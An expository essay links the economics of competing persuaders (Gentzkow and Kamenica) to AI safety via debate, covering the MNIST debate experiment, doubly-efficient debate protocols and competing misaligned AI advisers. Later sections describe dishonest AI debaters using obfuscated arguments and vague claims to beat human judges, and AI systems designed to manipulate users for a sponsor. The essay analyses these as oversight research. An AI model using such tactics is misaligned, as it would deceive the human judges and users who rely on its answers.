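# Competing senders and AI debate: when does rivalry between persuaders reveal the truth?

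## What Gentzkow and Kamenica proved about competing senders

Bayesian persuasion is the economic theory of influence through the choice of evidence. A prosecutor chooses which forensic tests to order, a drug company which trials to run, or a lobbyist which study to commission, and somebody else reads the results and makes a decision. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced the framework in 2011 with a single persuader. In 2017 they published two papers on several persuaders competing over the same decision, and asked whether competition leaves the decision-maker better informed. The case for adversarial courts and a free press has long rested on the belief that it does. AI safety via debate, a 2018 proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, rests on the same belief.

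A *sender* is a party that cares about a decision and chooses what information the decision-maker, or *receiver*, gets. Before anyone knows the true state of the world, each sender picks a *signal*, an experiment whose result depends on that state. The receiver starts from a *prior* belief, sees which experiments the senders ran and their results, and updates to a *posterior* belief by Bayes' rule. In this model, senders can't lie about results, but they still have considerable power because they can choose experiments that are likely to come out in their favor.

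### A trial with one lawyer, and with two

The standard illustration is a criminal trial. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), a draft of one of the two 2017 papers, extends it from one lawyer to two. The prior probability that the defendant is guilty is 0.3. The judge only wants to be right, so convicts when the posterior probability of guilt is at least 1/2. Whatever the truth, the prosecutor wants a conviction and the defence lawyer wants an acquittal.

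Suppose the prosecutor is the only sender. The prosecutor's best signal is a test that is positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people then test positive. A positive result puts the judge's posterior probability of guilt at exactly 1/2, just enough to convict, and a negative one puts it at 0. The judge convicts 60 people, despite knowing how the test works and that only 30 of the 100 are guilty. The verdict is right for the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 innocent ones who go free, so 70% of the time. The judge would be just as accurate with no evidence, because acquitting everyone is also right 70% of the time.

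A defence lawyer working alone orders no tests, since a prior of 0.3 already means acquittal.

With both lawyers in the game, the only equilibrium is full revelation, so the judge learns the truth for certain and convicts exactly the 30 guilty defendants. (Equilibrium here means Nash equilibrium, in which no sender can gain by changing only their own choice.) Neither lawyer wanted this much disclosure, and either would have revealed less alone.

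### Senders can add information but never take it away

The result follows because the receiver sees every signal. A sender can add evidence but cannot remove a rival's, so no sender can leave the receiver knowing less than they would learn from the other senders alone.

The *outcome* is the distribution of posteriors that all the signals together produce. One outcome is *more informative* than another if it is at least as useful to every decision-maker, whatever the decision. This ordering is due to the statistician David Blackwell. Some pairs of outcomes can't be ranked, because each is better for a different decision. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that, given the other senders' signals, a sender can bring about an outcome if and only if it is more informative than what those signals reveal by themselves.

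The "only if" half is the asymmetry just described. The "if" half needs the strong assumption that every sender can run any experiment, including one whose result is correlated with the rival's. In effect, a lawyer can order a follow-up test for exactly those defendants whose first test came back positive.

An outcome therefore cannot be an equilibrium if some sender prefers a more informative one, because that sender could supply the extra information. For example, the prosecutor's favourite outcome has posteriors of 0 and 1/2. The defence lawyer can add a test for the defendants at 1/2 that proves guilt in about 2% of those cases and lowers the rest to 0.49, so the judge acquits nearly all of them. The prosecutor can then add a test that splits 0.49 into 0 and 1/2, which wins back convictions in 98% of those cases. (The lawyers move simultaneously in the model, so these steps rule out candidate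 equilibria and don't describe a trial.) Further splits are possible unless every posterior is 0 or 1.

The general test uses two functions. A sender's *value function*, v̂(μ), is the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief μ and acts on it. Its *concavification*, V(μ), is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below v̂. Any further experiment splits a belief μ into several posteriors that average out to μ, and V(μ) is the highest expected payoff the sender could get from such a split. So the sender would like to reveal something more when V(μ) is higher than v̂(μ), and has no use for more evidence when the two are equal.

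With two or more senders, an outcome is an equilibrium exactly when v̂ = V for every sender at every posterior it produces. For the trial, with μ as the probability of guilt:

| Sender | Value function v̂(μ) | Concavification V(μ) | Beliefs where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | 0 below 1/2; 1 from 1/2 up | 2μ below 1/2; 1 from 1/2 up | 0, and everything from 1/2 to 1 |
| Defence lawyer | 0 below 1/2; −1 from 1/2 up | 0 below 1/2; 1 − 2μ from 1/2 up | everything below 1/2, and 1 |

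Only the beliefs 0 and 1 appear in every row of the last column. The table also gives the lone prosecutor's conviction rate, V(0.3) = 0.6.

The argument already made proves one direction. If the two functions differ for some sender at some posterior, that sender gains by adding an experiment there. For the other direction, take an outcome that passes the test for every sender, and let all the senders choose the same signal that produces it. No sender can reduce the information by backing out, because the others still supply it. They can only add information, and because the outcome passes the test, adding more doesn't benefit them. This argument requires at least two senders. Full revelation passes the test for the prosecutor, who would never choose it alone but can't undo it when a rival's signal already reveals everything.

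### When competition destroys information

The two 2017 papers give different answers about whether competition increases information. In the paper with the trial, where any sender can run any experiment, it tends to. In that setting, replacing collusion with competition, adding senders or pushing their interests further apart never makes the set of equilibrium outcomes less informative. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) instead allows each sender an arbitrary set of signals and finds the effect of competition "ambiguous in general".

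Their example, set out in the working paper that Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) first circulated six years before publication, has two drug companies. Each sells one drug, which works well for any given consumer with probability 0.2, independently of the other drug. Half the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy the better-looking drug only if it is more likely than not to work for them. Each firm either reveals nothing or lets every consumer find out whether its own drug works for them. The payoffs are the shares of consumers who buy, with firm 1's listed first:

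| | Firm 2 reveals nothing | Firm 2 reveals its drug |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 reveals nothing** | .25, .25 | .40, .20 |
| **Firm 1 reveals its drug** | .20, .40 | .34, .34 |

If neither firm reveals anything, the undemanding half of the market splits evenly between them and the demanding half buys nothing. If only firm 2 reveals, 80% of the undemanding consumers learn that its drug won't work for them and buy from firm 1, which gets .40 of the market. Firm 2 sells to the 20% of consumers in each half for whom its drug works. If both reveal, more of the demanding consumers buy, and each firm gets .34 of the market.

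Each firm sells more by revealing nothing, whatever the other does (.25 instead of .20 if the other reveals nothing, and .40 instead of .34 if the other reveals everything). So competing firms reveal nothing and have total sales of .50, while colluding firms would reveal everything and have total sales of .68. The firms are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the outcome is worse for consumers too.

Now suppose each firm can test its rival's drug as well as its own. Silence is no longer an equilibrium, because firm 1 can raise its payoff from .25 to .40 by exposing drug 2. That leaves firm 2 with .20, which it can raise to .34 by exposing drug 1. Once both drugs are exposed, neither firm can undo it. Full revelation is therefore an equilibrium, and with these payoffs it is the only one in which firms do not randomise. Demand and the firms' selfishness are unchanged, so the different result comes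 from letting each firm test both drugs.

### The condition that separates the two cases

Gentzkow and Kamenica call a setting *Blackwell-connected* if each sender, whatever the others do, can alone bring about any feasible outcome that is more informative than what the others reveal. The repaired drug market is Blackwell-connected, but the original is not, because firm 1 cannot reveal anything about drug 2.

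For a setting to be Blackwell-connected, each sender must be able to produce alone whatever all of them could produce together, but even that isn't quite enough. Suppose each sender can draw any number of independent samples except one. Any sender can then reach any feasible total alone. But if the others have drawn two samples in total, the remaining sender can't bring the total to three, because that would require drawing just one, so the setting is not Blackwell-connected. The condition can also fail when a sender must either reveal everything or stay silent, if others can reveal part of the truth.

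The main theorem compares equilibrium with the *collusive outcome*, which is what the senders would choose if they acted together to serve their joint interests. The collusive outcome is never more informative than an equilibrium, whatever the senders' preferences, if and only if the setting is Blackwell-connected.

In a connected setting, no equilibrium can be less informative than the collusive outcome. Suppose one were. The collusive outcome has the highest total payoff (the paper assumes there is only one such outcome), so at least one sender strictly prefers it to the equilibrium. The other senders together reveal no more than all the senders reveal in equilibrium, and therefore less than is revealed in the collusive outcome. Because the setting is connected, the dissatisfied sender can supply the missing information alone. That sender would gain by doing so, which contradicts the assumption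 that the senders were in equilibrium.

To prove the converse, Gentzkow and Kamenica start with a setting that isn't connected. In such a setting, for some set of choices by the other senders, there is a feasible outcome more informative than those choices alone that one sender cannot produce. They then construct preferences under which competition can reveal less than collusion. The other senders are indifferent to everything. This sender gets 1 from the unreachable outcome, 0 from staying silent while the others keep to their choices, and −1 from anything else. Colluding senders would pick the unreachable outcome. But when they compete, silence is an equilibrium, because no outcome this sender can reach gives it more than 0.

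These preferences over distributions of beliefs are made up, and not all such preferences could arise from caring about what a receiver does. Gentzkow and Kamenica note this, and leave open whether a weaker condition would be enough for senders who care only about the receiver's action and the state. So if a setting fails the condition, the guarantee fails for *some* preferences, but this doesn't show that competition does harm there.

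*The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure* (Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues, 2025) studies how much a receiver can lose when candidates reveal as much or as little as they like, but only about themselves, as the drug firms could at first. Full disclosure need not be an equilibrium. But if the candidates' qualities are independent and never negative, full information would be worth at most 22.19 times what the receiver gets in equilibrium, however many candidates there are. The worst-case ratio is somewhere between 2 and 22.19. If qualities can be negative, the ratio has no bound. A receiver can also change the game by committing in advance to a decision rule. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) shows that when sellers each know only their own quality, a buyer can always find a rule, possibly randomised, that makes full disclosure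 an equilibrium without making the buyer worse off.

### What the theorems leave open

"No less informative" is a weaker claim than "more informative", because some outcomes can't be ranked by informativeness. A competitive equilibrium can therefore reveal different facts from the collusive outcome, and those facts can be less useful to a particular receiver. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, the state has two dimensions, and the receiver cares about one a hundred times as much as the other. Two senders with identical interests would both prefer to reveal only the important dimension. But in one equilibrium they reveal only the trivial one, because each expects the other to reveal it and then gains nothing by disclosing the important one too. This leaves the receiver worse off than with a single sender.

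In the rich setting with two or more senders, full revelation is always an equilibrium, even if every sender dislikes it, because staying silent changes nothing when a rival reveals everything. Gentzkow and Kamenica call this prediction "seemingly unappealing" and suggest looking at the least informative equilibria, which all the senders prefer to any more informative ones. The interesting question is therefore when full revelation is the *only* equilibrium.

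Opposed interests alone do not guarantee full revelation. Suppose the prosecutor's pay rose in proportion to the judge's probability of guilt and the defence lawyer's fell by the same amount, making the game zero-sum. Because the judge's posteriors always average out to the prior, no experiment could change either lawyer's expected pay, and every outcome, including total silence, would be an equilibrium. The original trial forces disclosure because payoffs jump at 1/2, where a little more evidence can change the verdict. In a zero-sum game, full revelation is the only equilibrium if and only if payoffs are non-linear in belief between every pair of states. In equilibrium, no sender gains from splitting a posterior further, and since the gains sum to zero, no sender loses either. Every sender must therefore be indifferent to every split, which non-linearity rules out unless the posterior is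 already certain. If the lawyers care about more than the verdict and share a strong enough interest in secrecy, equilibria with less than full revelation reappear.

These results assume that evidence costs nothing, senders start with no private information, the receiver can process any amount of evidence, and no sender randomises. Timing also matters. If senders move in turn, one may stay quiet to avoid provoking a rival into revealing even more. *Collective Sampling* (2023) shows that persuasion over time can produce every outcome of the simultaneous game, as well as others, and that for each equilibrium of the game played over time, the simultaneous game has one that is at least as informative.

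### Independent evidence, and evidence that costs something

The least realistic assumption is probably that senders can tailor an experiment to a rival's results, which two lobbyists who commission separate studies can't do. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2022) give senders experiments whose results are independent once the state is fixed, so the setting is no longer Blackwell-connected. Nearly the same conclusion still holds for zero-sum senders. They reveal the truth in every equilibrium if and only if their payoffs are non-linear between every pair of states.

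Each sender can always reveal everything, so in a zero-sum game neither can do better or worse in equilibrium than under full revelation. Suppose the defence lawyer's test sometimes leaves the judge unsure. The prosecutor can then order a test that either clears the defendant completely or points so strongly to guilt that the defence's inconclusive results can't bring the judge's probability of guilt below 1/2. Some innocent people get convicted, so the prosecutor does better than under full revelation, and the defence's test can't be part of an equilibrium.

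Gentzkow and Kamenica's result requires that senders have a wide choice of experiments. Ravindran and Cui construct a zero-sum example in which the senders have only a few to choose from. Either sender alone would run a fairly informative experiment, but when they compete, both run a nearly uninformative one that only moves the judge's belief slightly away from the exact points where the rival benefits. Ravindran and Cui also find that when the game isn't zero-sum and the senders' evidence is independent, adding a sender or increasing disagreement can reduce what the judge learns.

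Disclosure costs can also undo the benefit of opposition. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) considers senders who may already hold hard evidence and decide whether to show it. If showing it is costly, each sender discloses less when another is added. A sender with middling evidence expects the other's disclosures to move the receiver towards the truth anyway, so it gains less by disclosing. As a result, adding a second sender can leave the receiver strictly worse off, even when the two senders want opposite things. If hiding evidence is costly instead, the effect reverses and each sender discloses more when another is added. If neither is costly, a second sender doesn't change the first one's behaviour.

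In all of these models, senders can withhold information but can't lie. In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) let senders lie, with a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. Many equilibria are then possible, and a sufficiently sceptical receiver can do better with one biased source than with two. Under Sanesi and Vaccari's rule for selecting an equilibrium, adding an opposed source helps the receiver if that source's penalty for lying is high enough.

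## The case that competition makes AI advisers honest

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from a different problem than Gentzkow and Kamenica did. People can train an AI system by showing it what to do or, if they can't do the task themselves, by rating its attempts. Neither method works when a task is so hard that people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. The paper proposes that a second AI system point out flaws in the first system's answer. This criticism may be flawed too, so the first system gets to reply, and the exchange continues until the dispute comes down to something a person can judge.

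### The debate game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Two AI systems, the debaters, see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge's instructions might be to choose the debater who "said the most useful true thing". Debates are needed only for training. Once deployed, the system can stop after step 2 and give its answer, which training should have made honest.

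The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. If the claim is true, they hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible in every Nash equilibrium. They also hope that self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, will find something close to such an equilibrium, and that the debaters will be about as capable as AI trained without safety measures, because developers might otherwise not use debate.

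Suppose Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday, in front of a judge. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for a trip to Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side doesn't expect anything more it could say to change the judge's mind.

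The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. Alice can't switch to Hawaii, since that would concede that Bali beats Alaska. The full case for any answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows only one branch. If both debaters are strong, they choose the branch that matters most, so the debate's outcome is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate individual Go moves can still learn which of two professionals is probably better by seeing who wins.

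### An early test with handwritten digits

In 2018, chatbots couldn't sustain an argument, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The debaters saw the image, but the judge, a small neural network, did not. One debater named the true digit and the other a false one. They then took turns revealing single pixels, four or six in total, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted those pixels better.

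The judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly when given six random pixels, and 88.9% when debaters chose the six pixels. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The debate test was fairly demanding, because the honest debater had to beat all nine possible lies about an image, each in a separate game.

In other ways the test favoured the honest debater. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't fake them, and the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

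The experiment assigned one side to lie, so it tested whether honesty beats lying, not whether debaters would learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues argue that if honesty beats lying, debaters will learn to be honest as long as training reaches optimal play. But the debaters in this experiment weren't trained. They were search algorithms that could try out sequences of pixels on the judge before each move.

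### How far the persuasion model fits

Irving and colleagues cite no economic work on persuasion. They arrived at debate while trying to understand *amplification*, a related proposal in which a person answers a hard question by breaking it into easier ones for an AI system. The resemblance to the 2017 model is still close enough to compare them item by item:

| | Persuasion model | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
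| Who tries to influence the decision | Senders | Debaters |
| What they choose | Signals, whose results they can't falsify | Statements, which may be false |
| What they know beforehand | Only the shared prior | Often the answer |
| When they move | All at once | In turn |
| What they want | Anything, including opposite things | To win, so the game is zero-sum |
| Who decides | A receiver who can process any amount of evidence | A judge with limited time and attention |

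The possibility of lying is probably the most important difference. The persuasion model assumes that senders can't lie, whereas debate works only if the judge can see through lies once a rival has challenged them. Even a little hard evidence can help the judge a lot. Irving and colleagues informally tried a game in which two people argue about whether a hidden photo shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. Alice can say that a certain pixel is green without revealing it. If she is lying, Bob can win by revealing that pixel, so if he doesn't, he has in effect admitted that she is right. Irving and colleagues found it extremely hard to lie in this game. But debate is useless if the judge can never check anything, as when two debaters argue about how a coin landed and nobody ever shows the coin.

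Debaters may also know the answer before they speak. Gentzkow and Kamenica exclude this because a sender's choice of experiment would then itself be a clue. For example, a defence lawyer who knows the client is guilty would avoid a DNA test, and a shrewd judge would treat that as evidence of guilt.

Taking turns creates another problem, since a sender may stay quiet to avoid provoking a rival. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that this can happen even in a Blackwell-connected setting where every sender always gets another chance to speak. Such silence seems less worrying when the judge picks a winner, since the side that is behind has nothing to lose by saying more.

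An older result matches debate more closely in some respects. In 1986 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied senders who already know the truth and whose messages are *verifiable*, so they can withhold information but can't lie. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, full revelation is the only equilibrium if, whatever the truth is, some sender wants it known. Debate meets that condition whenever the debaters defend different answers and one of the answers is right. If both defend the same wrong answer, neither wants the truth known, but either could win by switching to the right answer, provided the judge would recognise it as right.

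The MNIST game fits this older model well. Both debaters knew the digit, neither could misreport a pixel, and the honest debater's goal was for the judge to learn the truth. The judge still got 11% of the images wrong with six pixels, because the honest debater could reveal only three of them, which weren't enough to prove its case. The debaters could also reveal only pixels with ink. Many of the successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9, and the honest debater couldn't show the blank space where an 8 would have had ink.

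### Should the judge give a score or pick a winner?

We can infer something from the 2017 theorems about how to reward debaters, although the theorems are about persuasion rather than debate. Irving and colleagues worry that a win-or-lose verdict encourages a losing debater to gamble, as a Go player who is behind might start a big fight. Misleading the judge is one way to gamble. They suggest the judge could instead give Alice a score between −1 and 1, and give Bob its negative. An obvious choice is 2p − 1, where p is the judge's probability that Alice is right.

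This score is linear in the judge's belief, like the pay of the lawyers whose earnings rose or fell in proportion to the probability of guilt. In the persuasion model, it would therefore allow any outcome, including one in which the senders reveal nothing, whereas a verdict on a yes-or-no question would force them to reveal the truth.

The argument is weaker if the debaters already know the answer. Suppose a judge gives Alice's answer a probability of 0.3, so her score is −0.4. If she is as uncertain as the judge, conclusive evidence gives her a 30% chance of 1 and a 70% chance of −1, which also averages −0.4. If she knows she is right, she can raise her score to 1 by proving it. If she knows she is wrong, she will keep quiet, but Bob will gain by proving her wrong. A linear score therefore works well when debaters know the answer and can prove it, but it may work badly when they are as uncertain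 as the judge. For instance, neither debater would have a reason to run a simulation whose result it couldn't predict.

### What a single misaligned adviser reveals

A debater's only goal is to win, but a company might design its AI system to make users do something in particular, such as buy a sponsor's product. The persuasion model fits this case more directly. A company that releases an AI system with fixed weights has settled how the system will answer before the company knows the questions, much as a sender commits to an experiment before seeing the result.

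Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study how much a user can learn from one such system. In their model, the user tries to answer as many of n yes-or-no questions correctly as possible. The AI system has all the answers, and its goal is to get the user to say "yes" as often as possible. If the user would get R₀ questions right on average without help, the policy that best serves this goal raises that number to at most (n + R₀)/2, which is halfway from R₀ to a perfect score. Since the user can get half the questions right on average by guessing, R₀ is at least n/2, so the user's score can rise by at most 50%.

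The user often gains much less. If the answers are independent, the user gains nothing, because the AI system can manipulate each answer separately. In the lone prosecutor example, which has only one question, the judge was right 70% of the time with or without the prosecutor's test. When the answers are correlated, a message that misleads the user about one question may reveal something about another. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-question example in which the user's score rises by about 26%, so the largest possible gain in their model is between 26% and 50%.

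### Several advisers with different biases

A user can do much better with several misaligned AI systems than with one if the systems' biases offset each other. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, using a model that extends Bayesian persuasion to conversations. The model is a Stackelberg game. Each AI company first commits to a conversation rule, which specifies how its system will respond to anything the user might say. The user sees these rules and responds as well as possible, talking to the systems and then choosing an action. Unlike debaters, the companies care about what the user does, not who wins the argument.

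Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a when the state of the world is y, and let U₁, …, U_k be the companies' payoffs from that same action. The theorem requires non-negative weights w₁, …, w_k that sum to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and state

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

Some weighted average of the companies' payoff functions must nearly match the user's, apart from a constant. The set of all weighted averages of these functions is their *convex hull*. The user's payoff function can be close to the hull even if it is far from every individual company's.

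Suppose a doctor consults several AI systems. Each aims for good patient treatment but also favours its own sponsor's drug. A prescription for one sponsor's drug is a lost sale for the others, so these biases cancel out on average, leaving only the aim of good treatment. But if all the companies want doctors to prescribe more drugs in general, that shared bias remains in every weighted average of the systems' aims.

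When the condition holds, the user's expected payoff in every Nash equilibrium is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned AI system could provide. This version of the theorem also assumes that a perfectly aligned system could give the user enough information to identify the best action.

Collina and colleagues give an example with a judge and two lawyers. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge's payoff is always the sum of the lawyers' payoffs:

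| | Convict guilty | Convict innocent | Acquit guilty | Acquit innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prosecutor** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defence lawyer** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Judge** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose each lawyer ignores the other. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict everyone anyway. The defence lawyer orders a test that clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. On average the prosecutor gets 2/3, the defence lawyer gets 1 and the judge gets 5/3. If the judge knew the truth, the prosecutor would get 4/3, the defence lawyer 2/3 and the judge 2. The prosecutor would therefore gain by revealing everything, and the defence lawyer couldn't prevent it.

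The same reasoning rules out any equilibrium in which the judge gets less than 2. The lawyers' payoffs would then also add up to less than 2, so at least one of them would do better under full revelation and could bring it about alone. Gentzkow and Kamenica used essentially this argument to compare equilibrium with collusion. If the user's payoffs only approximately match the weighted average, each side of the comparison can be off by up to ε, so the guarantee is weaker by 2ε.

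In another version of the game, the user evaluates all the systems and then uses only the best one. The same guarantee holds, and it no longer requires that a perfectly aligned system could identify the best action. If the user were doing worse than the guarantee, any company could win the user over by offering the conversation rule best for the user, and at least one would gain by doing so.

Collina and colleagues also tested whether a mix of imperfect systems can match a person's preferences better than any one system. In one experiment, a language model with a plain prompt stood in for the human and scored 1,000 ethical scenarios. The same model, given 100 rewordings of that prompt, stood in for the misaligned AI systems. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single system. In a similar experiment with real film ratings, the reduction was about 71%. The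 weights mattered, because a simple average of the film raters did worse than the best single rater. These results make the condition more plausible, but they measure average error, while the theorem requires the error to be small for every action and state.

They then computed equilibria for small games with five or six AI systems. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and in most cases adding a second system helped the user significantly. The players were tables of payoffs, so these results show little about how language models would behave. The theory also assumes that users draw correct conclusions from everything they hear and that companies find an equilibrium, which is computationally hard even in simpler games.

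### When the advisers have many users

The theorem covers one user, or many with the same preferences. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users with different preferences and finds that the result depends on whether companies can treat users differently. A company can do this with a chatbot that remembers its users, but not with a model that anyone can download.

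The condition for many users is similar. Each company's payoff must split into one part per user, and for each user, a weighted sum of the companies' parts must nearly match that user's own payoff. If companies can personalise their systems, every user then does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned system that knows only what all the companies know. If each company must offer everyone the same system, there can be equilibria in which nobody learns anything.

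The proof uses an example with two companies and two users. There are 11 equally likely states, and each user gets 1 for naming the right one or 0.1 for playing safe. Company 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 names the right state and 2/3 if user 2 plays safe. Company 2's payoffs are the same with the users swapped. If each company must offer a single system to everyone, it has to inform both users or neither. When both companies say nothing, both users play safe and each company gets 2/3. Revealing the state would reduce this to 1/3, so both companies stay silent.

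If the companies can personalise, company 1 gains by informing user 1, and company 2 gains by informing user 2. Each user's payoff then rises from 0.1 to 1, while each company's falls from 2/3 to 1/3. The companies are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the drug firms that could test only their own products, but here the outcome benefits the people they are trying to influence.

A stronger condition protects users even when everyone gets the same system. Each company's payoff must be close to a weighted sum of the users' payoffs, with no negative weights, and each company must be able to reveal everything it knows. A company can then care more about some users than others, but it can't want any of them to choose badly. Collina and colleagues checked both conditions against US opinion surveys, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies. Errors were 30–40% larger for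 the stronger condition. Many individual models gave almost no weight to at least one group, but adding one or two more models greatly improved coverage of the groups.

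## The case that the rules of debate must do the work

In the persuasion models, a sender who wants the truth known can usually reveal it, and the receiver understands it at once. But AI debaters have limited computing power and human judges have limited time, so the honest side can be right and still lose. Several theorists therefore focus on the *debate protocol*, the rules that fix who says what and when, what the judge checks, and how the winner is decided. They assume that the debaters compete and ask which rules let the honest side win with the computing power it has.

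### What debate could settle with unlimited computing power

The oldest result comes from the 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues that proposed debate. The paper replaces the human judge with a computer program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of a feasible computation. If an AI system can show the judge a solution, the judge can also settle questions it couldn't answer alone. For example, the judge may be unable to find a seating plan for 200 wedding guests that separates those who don't get along, but it can check one.

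Two debaters extend the judge's reach much further. The theorem is that if the number of turns can also grow polynomially, then for any problem in *PSPACE* there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer when both debaters play optimally. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. It includes the question of who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play.

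For example, suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The answer is 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says 7. She must divide her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. Alice then divides her count for that half in the same way, and so on.

| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | How Alice divides it |
|---|---|---|---|
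| 1–16 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 2 | 3 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 |
| 9–12 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 |
| 9–10 | 0 | 1 | 9 is prime, 10 is not |

Alice's two figures must add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one of them is false too, and Bob can choose a false one each round. After four rounds they are arguing about whether 9 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 3. Since each round halves the range, a dispute about the number of primes up to a billion would take only 30 rounds. If Alice had said 6 and divided it correctly, Bob would have had no false figure to choose.

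But Bob has to know which half is wrong. For 300-digit numbers, the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 10¹⁵⁰ steps. The theorem avoids this problem because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem offers no guarantee when the honest side can't do the computation.

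### Making honesty affordable

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, look for rules under which the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem requires, and the judge does far less. They model a task as a computation of T steps, some of which call for human judgment. For instance, an AI system reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn might have to decide whether each study has a clear methodological flaw.

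The companion post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the simplest protocol in three steps:

1. Alice writes out all T steps, predicting what a human would say wherever the task needs human judgment.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a human at most one question, and decides for Alice if the step is right and for Bob if it is wrong.

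If Alice's conclusion is wrong, at least one of her steps is wrong, and Bob can find it by checking them all. The honest debater therefore wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest debater's work grows as T log T, only slightly faster than T. The judge's work grows as l log T, where l is the length of a question to the human. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the task is.

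Human raters often disagree, so in another version Alice predicts probabilities. She might say there is a 3/4 chance that a human would call a study flawed. The debaters then each supply part of a random number, so that neither controls it, and use it to choose which answer the review continues with. If Bob objects to the 3/4, the judge polls human raters, and Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 3/4.

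Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long task. The theorem therefore assumes that if no probability is off by more than δ, the chance of a "yes" at the end is off by at most Kδ, for some modest K. The honest side then wins at least 3/5 of the time. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the honest side can expect at least 0.2 and the other side at most −0.2, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap. The number of human answers grows as K² but doesn't depend on T. Even with K = 1, the judge in the published protocol would collect around 20 million answers to settle one objection, although a tighter analysis could probably reduce this a lot.

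A more basic limitation is that Alice must write out an argument that a human could check in full, given enough time. An AI system may get its answer from learned shortcuts that people can't follow, and the version they can follow may be too long to write. One remedy is recursion, where Alice writes a short argument and expands only the step that Bob disputes. If the argument has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 simpler ones, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But Bob must choose a step before seeing its details, and he may not know which one is wrong.

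### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano had already run into this problem in 2019 and 2020, when they tested debate with human debaters and judges. In *Debate update*, they report finding several ways to cheat and changing the rules to stop most of them. For example, dishonest debaters would say something vague and decide later what it had meant. To prevent this, they added *cross-examination*, which lets the opponent question an earlier saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate has gone since.

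They found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, false arguments split into so many plausible steps that no debater can feasibly find the faulty one. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false. But the honest debater would have to factor the number to dispute the false one every time as the range narrows, and RSA encryption relies on factoring being infeasible. A debater who guesses will almost certainly end up disputing a true claim.

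The judge can't reject every long argument that the opponent doubts, because a dishonest debater could then defeat a sound argument by saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Spot checks don't help much either, since nearly every step of the dishonest argument is correct too.

Barnes and Christiano doubt the RSA example would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. Their physics debates worried them more. For every physics question they were studying, they could apparently construct an obfuscated argument that looked just like an honest one. A debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong, then argues that it supports their answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has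 collected enough false premises to prove almost anything.

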